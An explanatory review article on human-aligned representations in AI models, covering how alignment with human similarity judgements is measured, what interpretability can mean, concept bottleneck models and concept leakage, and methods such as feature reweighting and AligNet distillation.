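# Human-aligned representations and the interpretability of AI systems in recommendation and decision support

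## What is a human-aligned representation?

A machine-learning model first turns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a film in a catalogue, into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. A mid-sized image model typically uses 768 numbers per picture. The numbers work as coordinates, so each input becomes a point in a space, and inputs that the model processes in similar ways lie close together. People also judge how similar things are. Most would say intuitively that a lizard is more like a dog than like a leaf. A human-aligned representation is one whose pattern of distances closely matches the pattern in people's similarity judgements.

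Ordinary training does not guarantee this. Engineers train an image model to name objects or to match pictures with captions, and any arrangement of points that lets it do so is acceptable. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background. After the researchers retrained it on simulated human judgements, it placed lizards among the other animals. They present such models as a step towards more robust and interpretable AI. Many researchers hope that people will understand these models more easily and benefit more from their help in choosing a product or making a diagnosis. Whether people will do so depends largely on what "interpretable" means and, before that, on how researchers measure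 the match between human and model representations.

### Inferring what is in people's heads

Psychologists cannot observe mental representations directly, so they infer them from behaviour, mostly from judgements of similarity. In the simplest task, a participant sees two items and rates how alike they are on a numerical scale. Researchers treat a high rating as a short distance, then use a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to search for an arrangement of points whose distances fit all the ratings. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) lists two common alternatives: arrangement tasks, in which people position many items at once so that similar ones lie together, and triplet judgements.

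In a triplet judgement, a person sees three items and picks the odd one out, or says which of two items is more like a reference. Participants do not have to decide what a similarity rating of 6 out of 10 means. The third item also provides context for the comparison. For example, people would group a dog with a lizard if the third item were a fern, but perhaps not if it were a cat.

The drawback of odd-one-out tasks is the number of questions they require. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, used pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, which yield 1.06 billion possible triplets. They collected 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people online, covering less than half a percent of the triplets. To estimate the rest, they fitted a statistical model that scores each object on 66 dimensions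 (some concern being an animal or a plant, others being colourful or green) and predicts choices from those scores. It predicted about 64% of choices correctly, where guessing would give 33%. The "human representation" in many of these studies is therefore a model's estimate, based on pooled answers from thousands of people who did not all answer alike.

Only the relations among items matter in such a reconstruction. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) illustrates this with two people, one of whom sees as green what the other sees as red. If both find red closer to purple than to green, the difference does no practical harm, since the structure is the same. This helps when comparing a person with a machine. A brain and a list of 768 numbers share no units, but one can compare their representational geometry, which is the pattern of distances or similarities among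 a set of items.

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys this kind of comparison across psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The systems may be two brains, two networks or, for human-aligned models, a network and a group of people. To compute a score, a researcher has to choose the items, the systems, what to measure in each system, how to turn the measurements into representations, and the function that compares them, and each choice can change the score.

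### Comparing two geometries

The usual procedure, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it for brain recordings, and it applies to models and human judgements with little change. The researcher takes one set of items and, for each system separately, computes the similarity of every pair. For a model this is often the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. For people it comes from ratings or triplets. The researcher puts each system's results in a table with the items along both sides, called a representational similarity matrix. (Many papers tabulate dissimilarities instead, which hold the same information.) The table is symmetric, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs. The researcher then correlates the values for these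 pairs in one table with those in the other.

Most studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs from most to least similar. There is little reason to think that a gap of 0.2 in a network's similarities corresponds to a gap of 0.2 in human ratings, and Nili and colleagues prefer to assume only that the order should match. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) still uses this method, with cosine distances and Spearman's rank correlation, to compare representations of images and captions with brain activity and similarity judgements.

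An invented example with four items shows the arithmetic. A lizard, a dog, a leaf and a fern make six pairs:

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard–dog | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Lizard–leaf | 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Lizard–fern | 0.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Dog–leaf | 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Dog–fern | 0.05 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Leaf–fern | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

When no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *m* is the number of pairs, which is six here. The ranks differ by two for lizard–dog, by one for lizard–leaf and lizard–fern, and not at all for the other pairs. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. A perfect match would score 1 and unrelated orders about 0, so this looks like a well-aligned model.

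The same numbers also give an odd one out for each set of three items. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) defines triplet accuracy as the share of triplets in which the model's most similar pair is the pair that people left together. For lizard, dog and leaf, people pick the leaf as the odd one out. The model's highest similarity is lizard–leaf, so its odd one out is the dog. The same happens when the fern replaces the leaf. In the two triplets that contain both plants, people and model agree, since leaf–fern is the closest pair for both. The model's triplet accuracy is therefore two out of four, not far above the one in three expected from guessing.

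Both scores are correct, but they weight the model's errors differently. Six pairs allow fifteen comparisons of one pair with another, and the model gets thirteen of them in the human order. It reverses the order of lizard–dog and lizard–leaf, and of lizard–dog and lizard–fern. These two errors determine the result of two of the four triplets, so they lower the triplet score more than the rank correlation, which reflects the order of all six pairs. Other measures give different scores again. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of comparisons in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, gives 0.73. The Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, gives 0.51. A developer could therefore make the model look more human-aligned by reporting only the highest score.

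Counting right and wrong choices also hides how close each choice was. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) therefore turns similarities into probabilities. The more similar two items are, the more likely the third is to be the odd one out. To compute an item's probability, one divides each pair's similarity by a constant *T*, takes the exponential, and divides the result for the other two items by the sum over all three pairs. A smaller *T* makes the assumed choice more decisive without changing the similarities. For lizard, dog and leaf, the model in the table would pick the dog as the odd one out with a probability of 0.46 if *T* is 1, and 0.99 if *T* is 0.1.

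An example with four items is fragile, but the problem persists with more data. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a geometry they had built, so they knew the right answer. Under Spearman's correlation, two crude models that merely sorted items into categories scored significantly better than the true one. Kendall's version ranked the true model first, and they recommend it whenever some of the competing models predict many ties. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues give a starker example, in which one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Predicting each system's activity from the other's by regression would make them look identical. Similarity analysis would make them look very different, even though they carry the same information. The survey sensibly recommends using several measures and seeing which conclusions hold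 up.

### How high a score can go, and at what level of detail

People disagree with one another, so no model can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given this disagreement. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* estimates it from an experiment in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. For each triplet, it compares one person's answer with the majority answer of the other 29. These matched 67.8% of the time, so a model that scores 62% on such data is close to the ceiling.

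Carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the two answers matched about 86% of the time, compared with roughly 68% between people. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised the first figure. Even so, the gap suggests that individuals hold fairly steady views that differ from other people's.

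For rank correlations, the noise ceiling is a range. Nili and colleagues get the upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the group average. This bound is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own data. Leaving that person out of the average gives the lower bound. If the best model scores below the range, a better model is possible. If it reaches the range but the range is low, the experiment needs better data.

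"Ceiling" is slightly misleading for the triplet version, which measures how often one person agrees with the majority. A model that predicts the majority's choices well can score higher than the typical person. Some of the models that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained scored 66% to 69% on triplets where the human figure was 62%.

Those triplets were coarse-grained, meaning they compared items from broadly different categories. Fine-grained alignment concerns relations within one category. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the similarity of two butterfly species as an example of a fine-grained question, and the similarity of a buffalo to a spider relative to grass as a coarse-grained one. A model can be aligned at one level and not the other. For example, a network may sort dog breeds much as people do without systematically representing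 that dogs and fish are both animals. The model in the four-item example makes a coarse-grained error when it puts the lizard with the plants. Agreement between people, which sets the ceiling for a model, also varies with the type of triplet. In the judgements that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected from 473 people, agreement was 62% for coarse-grained triplets, 66% for fine-grained ones, and 89% for triplets that tested where one category ends and another begins. A claim that a model is "human-aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level.

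### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

Even when the match is good at the level of interest, people who call the model interpretable may mean that it has any of three properties, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

Legibility is how accurately people can say what a representation, or a feature within it, responds to. A feature is a direction or unit in the representation that responds to some property of the input, such as fur or wheels. Colin and colleagues tested legibility by showing participants pictures that strongly activate a feature, then asking them to click where it would respond in a new picture or to describe it in words. The definition requires accuracy because people can feel they understand a feature when they do not. Participants were most confident in describing the features of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, yet that model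 came last of six on the clicking task.

Usefulness is how much people's decisions, learning or choices improve with the model's help. In case-based decision support, for example, a program might show a dermatologist who is examining a mole five earlier moles that are close to it in the program's representation, each with its diagnosis. The program's usefulness is how much more often the dermatologist is right with the five cases than without them, which could be zero even if the display is perfectly legible.

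An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the same program displays its five cases as the grounds for the verdict "malignant", but the network reached that verdict from a ruler lying next to the mole in the photograph. The explanation is false, even if the dermatologist understands the cases and diagnoses better for having seen them. Faithfulness is hard to check, and this difficulty also affects tests of legibility. Colin and colleagues had to score clicks against a computed heatmap of where the feature responds, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. When they rescored the clicks with a second, independent method, the broad order of the models stayed the same.

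### Not the alignment of values

A human-aligned representation does not guarantee that a system is aligned in the sense usually meant in AI safety, which is that it pursues what people want or ought to want. Two voters can agree completely about which politicians are similar and still want different ones to win. In the same way, a film service could group its films exactly as viewers do and then use those groupings to recommend whatever keeps them watching longest.

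Two systems can also reach the same conclusions from different representations. Oktar and colleagues give the example of early astronomers, who made nearly the same predictions about where planets would appear in the sky whether they put the sun or the earth at the centre. They worry about something similar in chatbots, whose developers train them to produce answers that human raters approve of. This training reduces visible disagreement, but it may leave a chatbot with representations very different from people's, without anyone being able to detect the difference. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that a human-like structure might at least prepare a model for more targeted work on its values, but they treat value alignment as a separate goal that is notoriously hard to define or measure.

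## Why might a human-like representation be easier to understand and use?

Researchers often infer that a representation is understandable simply because it is human-like. In November 2025, *Nature* published AligNet, a method that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used to retrain image models on simulated human judgements. One of the researchers, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind, said in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) that the method makes representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable".

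That "therefore" was a prediction at the time. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) list tests of whether the retrained models agree with human judgements, learn from a single example and cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. None of these tests measures whether people understand the models. When Colin and colleagues later ran their clicking experiment, they knew of no earlier study of whether more human-aligned models have more interpretable features.

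There is an argument behind the prediction, though, and it has four premises:

1. People understand a system through the concepts they already have. (Empirical: a claim about psychology.)
2. An explanation of the system is a message in those concepts. (Conceptual: a proposal about what explanations are.)
3. The message succeeds only if the model's concepts change when the person's do. (Conceptual: a condition for a word to keep its meaning between speaker and listener.)
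4. Training a model towards human judgements brings its concepts and people's together. (Empirical.)

If all four hold, this kind of training makes a model easier to explain. Whether it also makes the model more useful depends on whether people make better decisions when they understand the model, which is a separate empirical question.

### Explanation as communication

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the fullest defence of the conceptual premises. Their example is a classifier that labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". A heatmap of the pixels that mattered most cannot show whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness, so someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell how the classifier would label a red bus. Marconato and colleagues conclude that explanations need concepts, and they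 treat interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person.

Studies of human conversation lend this some support. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to misunderstand each other when they meant different things by a word. They also cite a brain-imaging study of storytelling, in which the listener's brain activity matched the speaker's only when the listener understood the story. The imaging result is weaker evidence than it looks, because understanding may cause the match rather than result from it.

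Shared concepts may also help a machine understand a person. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse systems that infer what people want from what they do. Such a system can go systematically wrong if it misjudges the concepts behind a choice. For example, if a viewer picks three films set in Paris because of an actor, a film service might wrongly infer that the viewer likes films set in Paris. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, go further and argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

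*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) disputes the premise about existing concepts. Hewitt and colleagues agree that interpretability is a communication problem, but they think people will have to learn some of the machine's concepts and coin new words for them. Their best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that human players lacked and taught them to four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines improve. They also warn that familiar labels encourage wishful thinking, because researchers who call something a "sentiment neuron" tend to stop looking for ways it differs from sentiment.

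This seems right about what people can learn, but it does not rule out a weaker version of the premise. All four grandmasters had won world championship titles, and researchers chose the concepts to be within their reach. A person choosing a film will not study the recommender's concepts first, and a busy doctor may not either. For them, a model that already uses familiar concepts has a clear practical advantage. Conversation could also resolve some differences between the user's concepts and the system's without any training. *Alignment Games* (2026) considers a user who asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", which could mean brighter colours, rounder lettering or cartoons. It proposes structured exchanges in which the user and the system can settle what the phrase means.

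### What it takes for two sets of concepts to match

Marconato and colleagues explain their definition of alignment with a game. An observer has a row of knobs, one for each concept they understand, such as the colour or shape of an object in a picture. A row of dials beside the knobs shows the numbers in the machine's representation. If the observer turns the colour knob and can tell which dial moves with it, they can label that dial "colour". The machine's concepts are aligned with the observer's if the observer can label every dial that appears in explanations this way.

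In the formal version, each of these dials *m* must have exactly one knob *g* such that *m* = *μ*(*g*, *n*), where *μ* is some function and *n* is random noise. Every knob must have at least one dial. Two conditions then apply:

- **No mixing.** As long as knob *g* stays put, dial *m* must not respond to changes in anything else, including things for which the observer has no concept.
- **A consistent direction.** Turning the knob up must always raise the dial on average, or always lower it.

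An invented example shows how mixing causes trouble. Suppose the observer scores colour as 0 for blue and 1 for red, and shape as 0 for a ball and 1 for a cube. The machine's first dial shows colour minus shape and its second shows colour plus shape, each divided by √2.

| Object | Colour | Shape | First dial | Second dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
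| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The second dial reads 0.71 for both a red ball and a blue cube. If the explanation for a decision is that the second dial was at 0.71, the observer learns nothing about colour alone or shape alone. Turning either the colour knob or the shape knob moves both dials, so neither dial can be labelled "colour" or "shape".

The second condition rules out a dial that depends only on size but peaks for medium-sized objects. Such a dial mixes no factors, but a low reading could mean that the object is either tiny or huge. Machine-learning researchers have long sought "disentangled" representations, in which each unit encodes at most one underlying factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition alone, so alignment requires more than disentanglement. They allow some mixing within a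 group of related concepts, such as the coordinates of an object's position, provided that people can follow it, which only studies with users can establish.

They acknowledge that alignment does not guarantee successful communication, because an observer may misread a perfectly aligned explanation through inattention, confusion or overload. They also note that communication does not need perfect alignment. People can communicate with slightly different meanings, and only the concepts that appear in the messages have to match. For example, explaining why an apple counts as ripe requires a shared idea of red but not of blue. The "only if" in the third premise is therefore too strong, and "roughly, for the concepts in use" would be safer.

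Alignment also depends on the observer. A pathologist may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. The physical causes of an image also cannot replace the observer's concepts. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know only that it is red. Marconato and colleagues therefore doubt that concept labels from crowd workers or online collections can guarantee alignment with any particular person. Similarity judgements pooled from thousands of people have the same weakness.

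Many explanation tools translate a model's internal representation into a list of concepts for display. The list is aligned if its concepts match the person's and faithful if it accurately reflects the internal representation, and it can be either without the other. However, Marconato and colleagues argue that a faithful translation would take fewer labelled examples to learn if the internal representation were aligned. With *k* independent yes-or-no concepts, finding the right translation from an unaligned representation could take up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> labelled examples, even in an idealised case. From an aligned one, the number is proportional to *k*, because changing each concept once shows which part of the representation encodes it. For 20 concepts, that is the difference between about a million examples and a few dozen at most.

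### Matching distances without matching names

AligNet trains on similarity judgements, which are about distances between items, whereas Marconato and colleagues' definition is about individual dials. A model can match the distances perfectly and still fail on the dials, as the machine in the table does. It rotates the space by 45 degrees, which leaves every distance unchanged. The red ball and the blue cube are 1.41 apart whether the distance is calculated from colour and shape or from the two dials, and the other five pairs also agree. The machine would score a perfect 1 in a representational similarity analysis, yet the observer could not name either of its dials.

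*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) notes that shifting a representation, rotating it or stretching it equally in every direction typically leaves the usual similarity scores unchanged. This is useful for comparing brains with networks, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what a particular unit means.

Conversely, a representation can have dials that are easy to name but distances that don't match the observer's judgements. Suppose a machine has one dial for colour and one for shape, and we multiply the colour dial by ten. Both dials still meet the definition, and the observer can name them easily. But the red ball is now ten times as far from the blue ball as from the red cube, whereas the observer would judge the two distances equal.

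Rotation is a mild problem, since no information is lost and someone could rotate the space back. A technique called concept whitening does roughly this, rotating the space until examples of a named concept register most strongly along a chosen axis. But it needs named examples, and odd-one-out choices don't include names. Even a consistent translation can attach the wrong names. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a model with "Latin" concepts that correspond systematically to "English" ones but have opposite meanings, so someone has to match and relabel them.

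The fourth premise therefore contains two claims. The first, which AligNet's results support, is that training on human judgements brings a model's distances closer to people's. The second is that closer distances give people concepts they can name. This does not follow from the first claim, but it is plausible. A model that groups lizards with plants probably has no clean direction for "animal", and one that keeps animals together is more likely to have one. Some uses also need only the distances. If a program justifies its advice by showing similar past cases, a user can judge those cases without naming anything inside the model.

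### Concept bottleneck models and what leaks through them

An alternative approach is to train a network directly on concepts that people already have names for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that first predict a list of human concepts from an image, then predict the answer from that list alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer was a grade for the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the answer was one of 200 species.

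People can edit the list. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that entry and see how the grade changes. In simulations, such corrections improved accuracy substantially. The bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On X-rays, the best versions had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). On birds, the best version named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got only about 3% of the individual attributes wrong. The drawback is that every training image needs concept labels as well as an answer.

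Koh and colleagues took accurate concept predictions as a sign that the model's concepts matched the human ones. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this sign can be misleading. They trained a network to predict two concepts for pictures of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. Their data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every picture. The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

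The extra information came from the first network's output, which was a probability rather than a plain "no". That probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0, and the second network can use such differences. Researchers call this concept leakage. It happened here even though the first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage with concept whitening and with meaningless concepts they generated at random.

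Leakage violates the no-mixing condition, and Marconato and colleagues prove that a fully aligned representation cannot leak. Leakage also means that a concept can be easy to read without faithfully explaining the model's output. A radiologist may know what "bone spur: 0.8" is supposed to mean, but if the score also carries traces of which hospital took the X-ray, the displayed concept is not the whole reason for the grade. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) measure leakage by comparing how much information the predicted and true concepts carry about the answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a version in which a concept's leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the predicted concept removes, minus the share that the true concept would remove, with negative results set to zero. Parisini and Chakraborti report that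 their measures strongly predict how a model behaves when people edit its concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In most types of bottleneck model tested, the geometry was closer to that of the concept labels than an ordinary network's was, but the units were not consistently better at keeping concepts apart. If training on named concepts does not reliably separate them, training on similarity judgements, which do not name any concepts, probably can't be relied on to do so either.

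Almudévar and colleagues penalize any information in a unit that its concept does not account for. On one set of artificial images, the units of a standard bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about a relevant factor missing from the concept list. The strictest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy on the task fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On bird images, where the listed concepts are more informative about the answer, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. They regard the drop as informative because accuracy on the concepts barely changed, so the lost accuracy on the task must have come largely from information outside the list.

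Few users would accept a model that is right only a quarter of the time, even if its concepts were clean. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model must get the missing information elsewhere. The paper considers leakage benign if the unnamed part of the representation holds the relevant information that the list lacks and the information about each named concept also stays in that concept's own unit. In an experiment with only 22 bird attributes, a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73% of birds correctly, against 48% for a model designed not to leak. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well and gave the most weight to nearly the same ones.

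This defends such models well as tools, but less well as sources of explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list, but this conflates the completeness of the list with the completeness of the explanation. If a model uses only 22 attributes, they fully explain how it reached its answer, even when the answer is wrong. If 500 unnamed units also feed into the result, the answer is better, but the same list explains only part of it. A birdwatcher may reasonably prefer the better answer, while an auditor checking why a bank refused a loan may prefer the full explanation.

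Editing is also less safe than the defence suggests. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm of a correction as the model's expected error after it minus the expected error before. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when one of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions holds exactly and the other holds almost exactly. This is because the final step uses the named and unnamed parts together, so changing one while the other stays fixed can move the error elsewhere instead of removing it. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends training the model to do well once someone has corrected every concept. Verghese and colleagues found that this does not reliably protect against harm when someone corrects only a few, which is more likely in a clinic because nobody will check a hundred entries for each patient.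 Penalising the model whenever one more correction raises the error made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less harmful, without reducing accuracy.

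## How are a model's representations made more human-like?

Labelling every training image with named concepts is expensive, so most attempts to make a model's geometry more human-like start from similarity judgements, which only require people to compare a few pictures. The first methods left the trained network alone and changed only how similarity was computed from its features. AligNet instead retrains the network. A 2026 study moves a model's distances closer to people's without using any human judgements.

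### Reweighting a trained network's features

In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) had more than 1,200 people rate the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10. The photographs came in six sets of 120, including animals, fruits and furniture, and every pair within a set received ten ratings. The researchers also computed similarities for the same pairs from the features of several image classifiers, by multiplying the two photographs' values on each feature and adding up the products. Similarities from the best classifier, VGG, which has 4,096 features in the layer they used, explained 58% of the variance in people's ratings of animals, but only 19% for furniture.

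They improved the match by giving each feature a weight:

*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*ik*</sub> *f*<sub>*jk*</sub>

Here *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the predicted similarity of photographs *i* and *j*, *f*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the value of feature *k* for photograph *i*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that feature's weight. In matrix form this is *S* = *FWF*<sup>T</sup>, where *W* has the weights on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Ridge regression finds the weights by minimising the squared error in predicting the ratings plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, 4,096 weights could easily fit the quirks of the 7,140 pairs in a set.

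For example, suppose a network has one feature for being an animal and another for being green. A lizard scores 1 and 2 on them, a dog 1 and 0, and a leaf 0 and 2. With equal weights, the similarity is 1 for lizard and dog and 4 for lizard and leaf. If the animal feature gets a weight of 3 and the green feature a weight of 0.5, the similarities become 3 and 2, so the lizard is now more similar to the dog than to the leaf.

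The weights raised the variance explained from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture, which is about as high as the reliability of the ratings allows. Those tests used new pairs, but the photographs had also appeared in training pairs. When Peterson and colleagues kept the photographs separate as well, the figures fell to 74% and 35%. The weights also transferred badly between domains, and those learned from animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, far less than the unweighted features did. Fitting one set of weights to all six domains worked better, raising the variance explained from 30% to 60%.

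They also tested how the reweighting affects people's learning. They sorted new photographs into two, three or four categories by grouping those that were close together in either the original or the reweighted representation. Then 1,440 people tried to learn the categories by guessing and finding out whether they were right. People learned the categories from the reweighted representation more easily. This is early evidence that human-aligned groupings are easier to learn, although the participants got no advice or explanation from a model.

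Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, pointed out a weakness in weighting features one at a time. The method makes most sense if each feature means something, but a feature need not, because a classifier's features can be rotated without changing its answers if its final layer undoes the rotation. Suppose the network in the example had one feature for "animal plus green" and one for "animal minus green". No positive weights on those two features could make the lizard closer to the dog than to the leaf.

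They solved this by letting *W* be a full matrix, which can mix features as well as stretch them. They used 112,784 comparisons in which people said which of two birds was more like a third. If *z*<sub>*q*</sub> is the list of features for the reference bird and *z*<sub>*r*</sub> the list for one of the others, the similarity is *s*<sub>*qr*</sub> = *z*<sub>*q*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Wz*<sub>*r*</sub>. The probability that a person chooses bird 1 over bird 2 is then 1 / (1 + exp(*s*<sub>*q*2</sub> − *s*<sub>*q*1</sub>)). VGG's unaltered features predicted 67.8% of the choices, Peterson's method 78.0%, and the full matrix 90.3%.

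The best version also allowed A's similarity to B to differ from B's similarity to A, which no ordinary distance measure allows. Psychologists have long known that people judge similarity asymmetrically. Attarian and colleagues suggest that someone might find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea, because each comparison brings a different property to mind. As with Peterson's weights, accuracy was lower on photographs that were not in the training data, so the 90.3% partly reflects a close fit to 208 particular pictures of birds.

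### How AligNet works

The millions of odd-one-out choices in the THINGS data cover only 1,854 images. According to Lampinen and Greff, a powerful vision model trained directly on these choices soon overfits and forgets many of its earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with two models, the models nearly always became worse at recognising objects from a single example. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to adjust one model, the teacher. The teacher then labels a much larger set of images to train other models, the students.

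**Fitting the teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with captions. Its own parameters stay fixed. The researchers add a linear transformation on top, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, which turns each list of 1,152 numbers into a new list of the same length. This is a direct descendant of the earlier methods. For each THINGS triplet, they convert the three similarities into probabilities that each pair is the closest, using the exponential formula described earlier. They compare these with estimates of how people's choices would divide. Most triplets have only one human answer, so the estimates come from a separate statistical model of the human data. Training then minimises

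(1/*n*) Σ<sub>triplets</sub> Σ<sub>pairs</sub> *p* log(*p*/*q*) + *λ*‖*W* − *w̄I*‖²

where *p* is the estimated human probability for a pair and *q* is the teacher's. The first part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the second part, *I* is the identity matrix and *w̄* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*. This part penalises any change other than stretching the whole space equally, so the teacher keeps most of what it already encodes about which images are close neighbours. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The transformation raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS triplets from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%.

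The teacher next processes about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. A clustering algorithm sorts them into 500 groups by their positions in the teacher's transformed space, and each new triplet has two images from one group and one from another. Students trained on completely random triplets were consistently and substantially worse at learning from one example. ImageNet's own category labels worked as well as the clusters, but clustering doesn't need labels.

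The researchers drew ten million triplets and had the teacher assign probabilities to the three pairs in each. These "soft" labels contain more information than a single choice would. For lizard, dog and leaf, the teacher might give 0.7 to lizard–dog, 0.2 to lizard–leaf and 0.1 to dog–leaf. A student can learn from this that the leaf is the odd one out, and also that it is closer to the lizard than to the dog.

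**Training the students.** Each student computes its own probabilities for the same triplets, and training brings them closer to the teacher's. This is called distillation. The loss for a batch of *B* triplets is

(1/*B*) Σ<sub>triplets</sub> Σ<sub>pairs</sub> *p*<sub>teacher</sub> log(*p*<sub>teacher</sub>/*p*<sub>student</sub>) + *λ*‖*θ** − *θ*‖²

where *θ** stands for the student's parameters before this training and *θ* for its current ones. The second part discourages the student from moving far from where it began, for the same reason as the penalty on the teacher. If a student gives 0.2 to lizard–dog, 0.7 to lizard–leaf and 0.1 to dog–leaf, the first part of the loss for that triplet is about 0.63. If its probabilities move to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.03. Unlike the teacher, the student can change all its layers to get there.

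Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this method to student models that had learned in quite different ways, including classifying images, writing captions, matching images with captions, and finding structure in unlabelled images. The students learn about human judgement only from the teacher's imitation of it, including its mistakes, and never train directly on human choices.

### How closely the aligned models match people

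The student models' scores on THINGS showed relative increases of between 21% and 74%. A mid-sized classifier's score rose from 34.9%, barely better than guessing, to 60.5%. The gains carried over to data from other people and other tasks. In one experiment, participants had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The same classifier's rank correlation with their arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

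The judgements from 473 people mentioned earlier make up a dataset called Levels, in which five people judged each triplet. The table gives the range of scores for the five mid-sized students.

| Type of triplet | Agreement between people | Before AligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.92% | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% |
| Fine-grained | 65.92% | 46.04–62.92% | 60.02–62.92% |
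| Category boundary | 89.21% | 70.37–90.09% | 93.09–94.03% |

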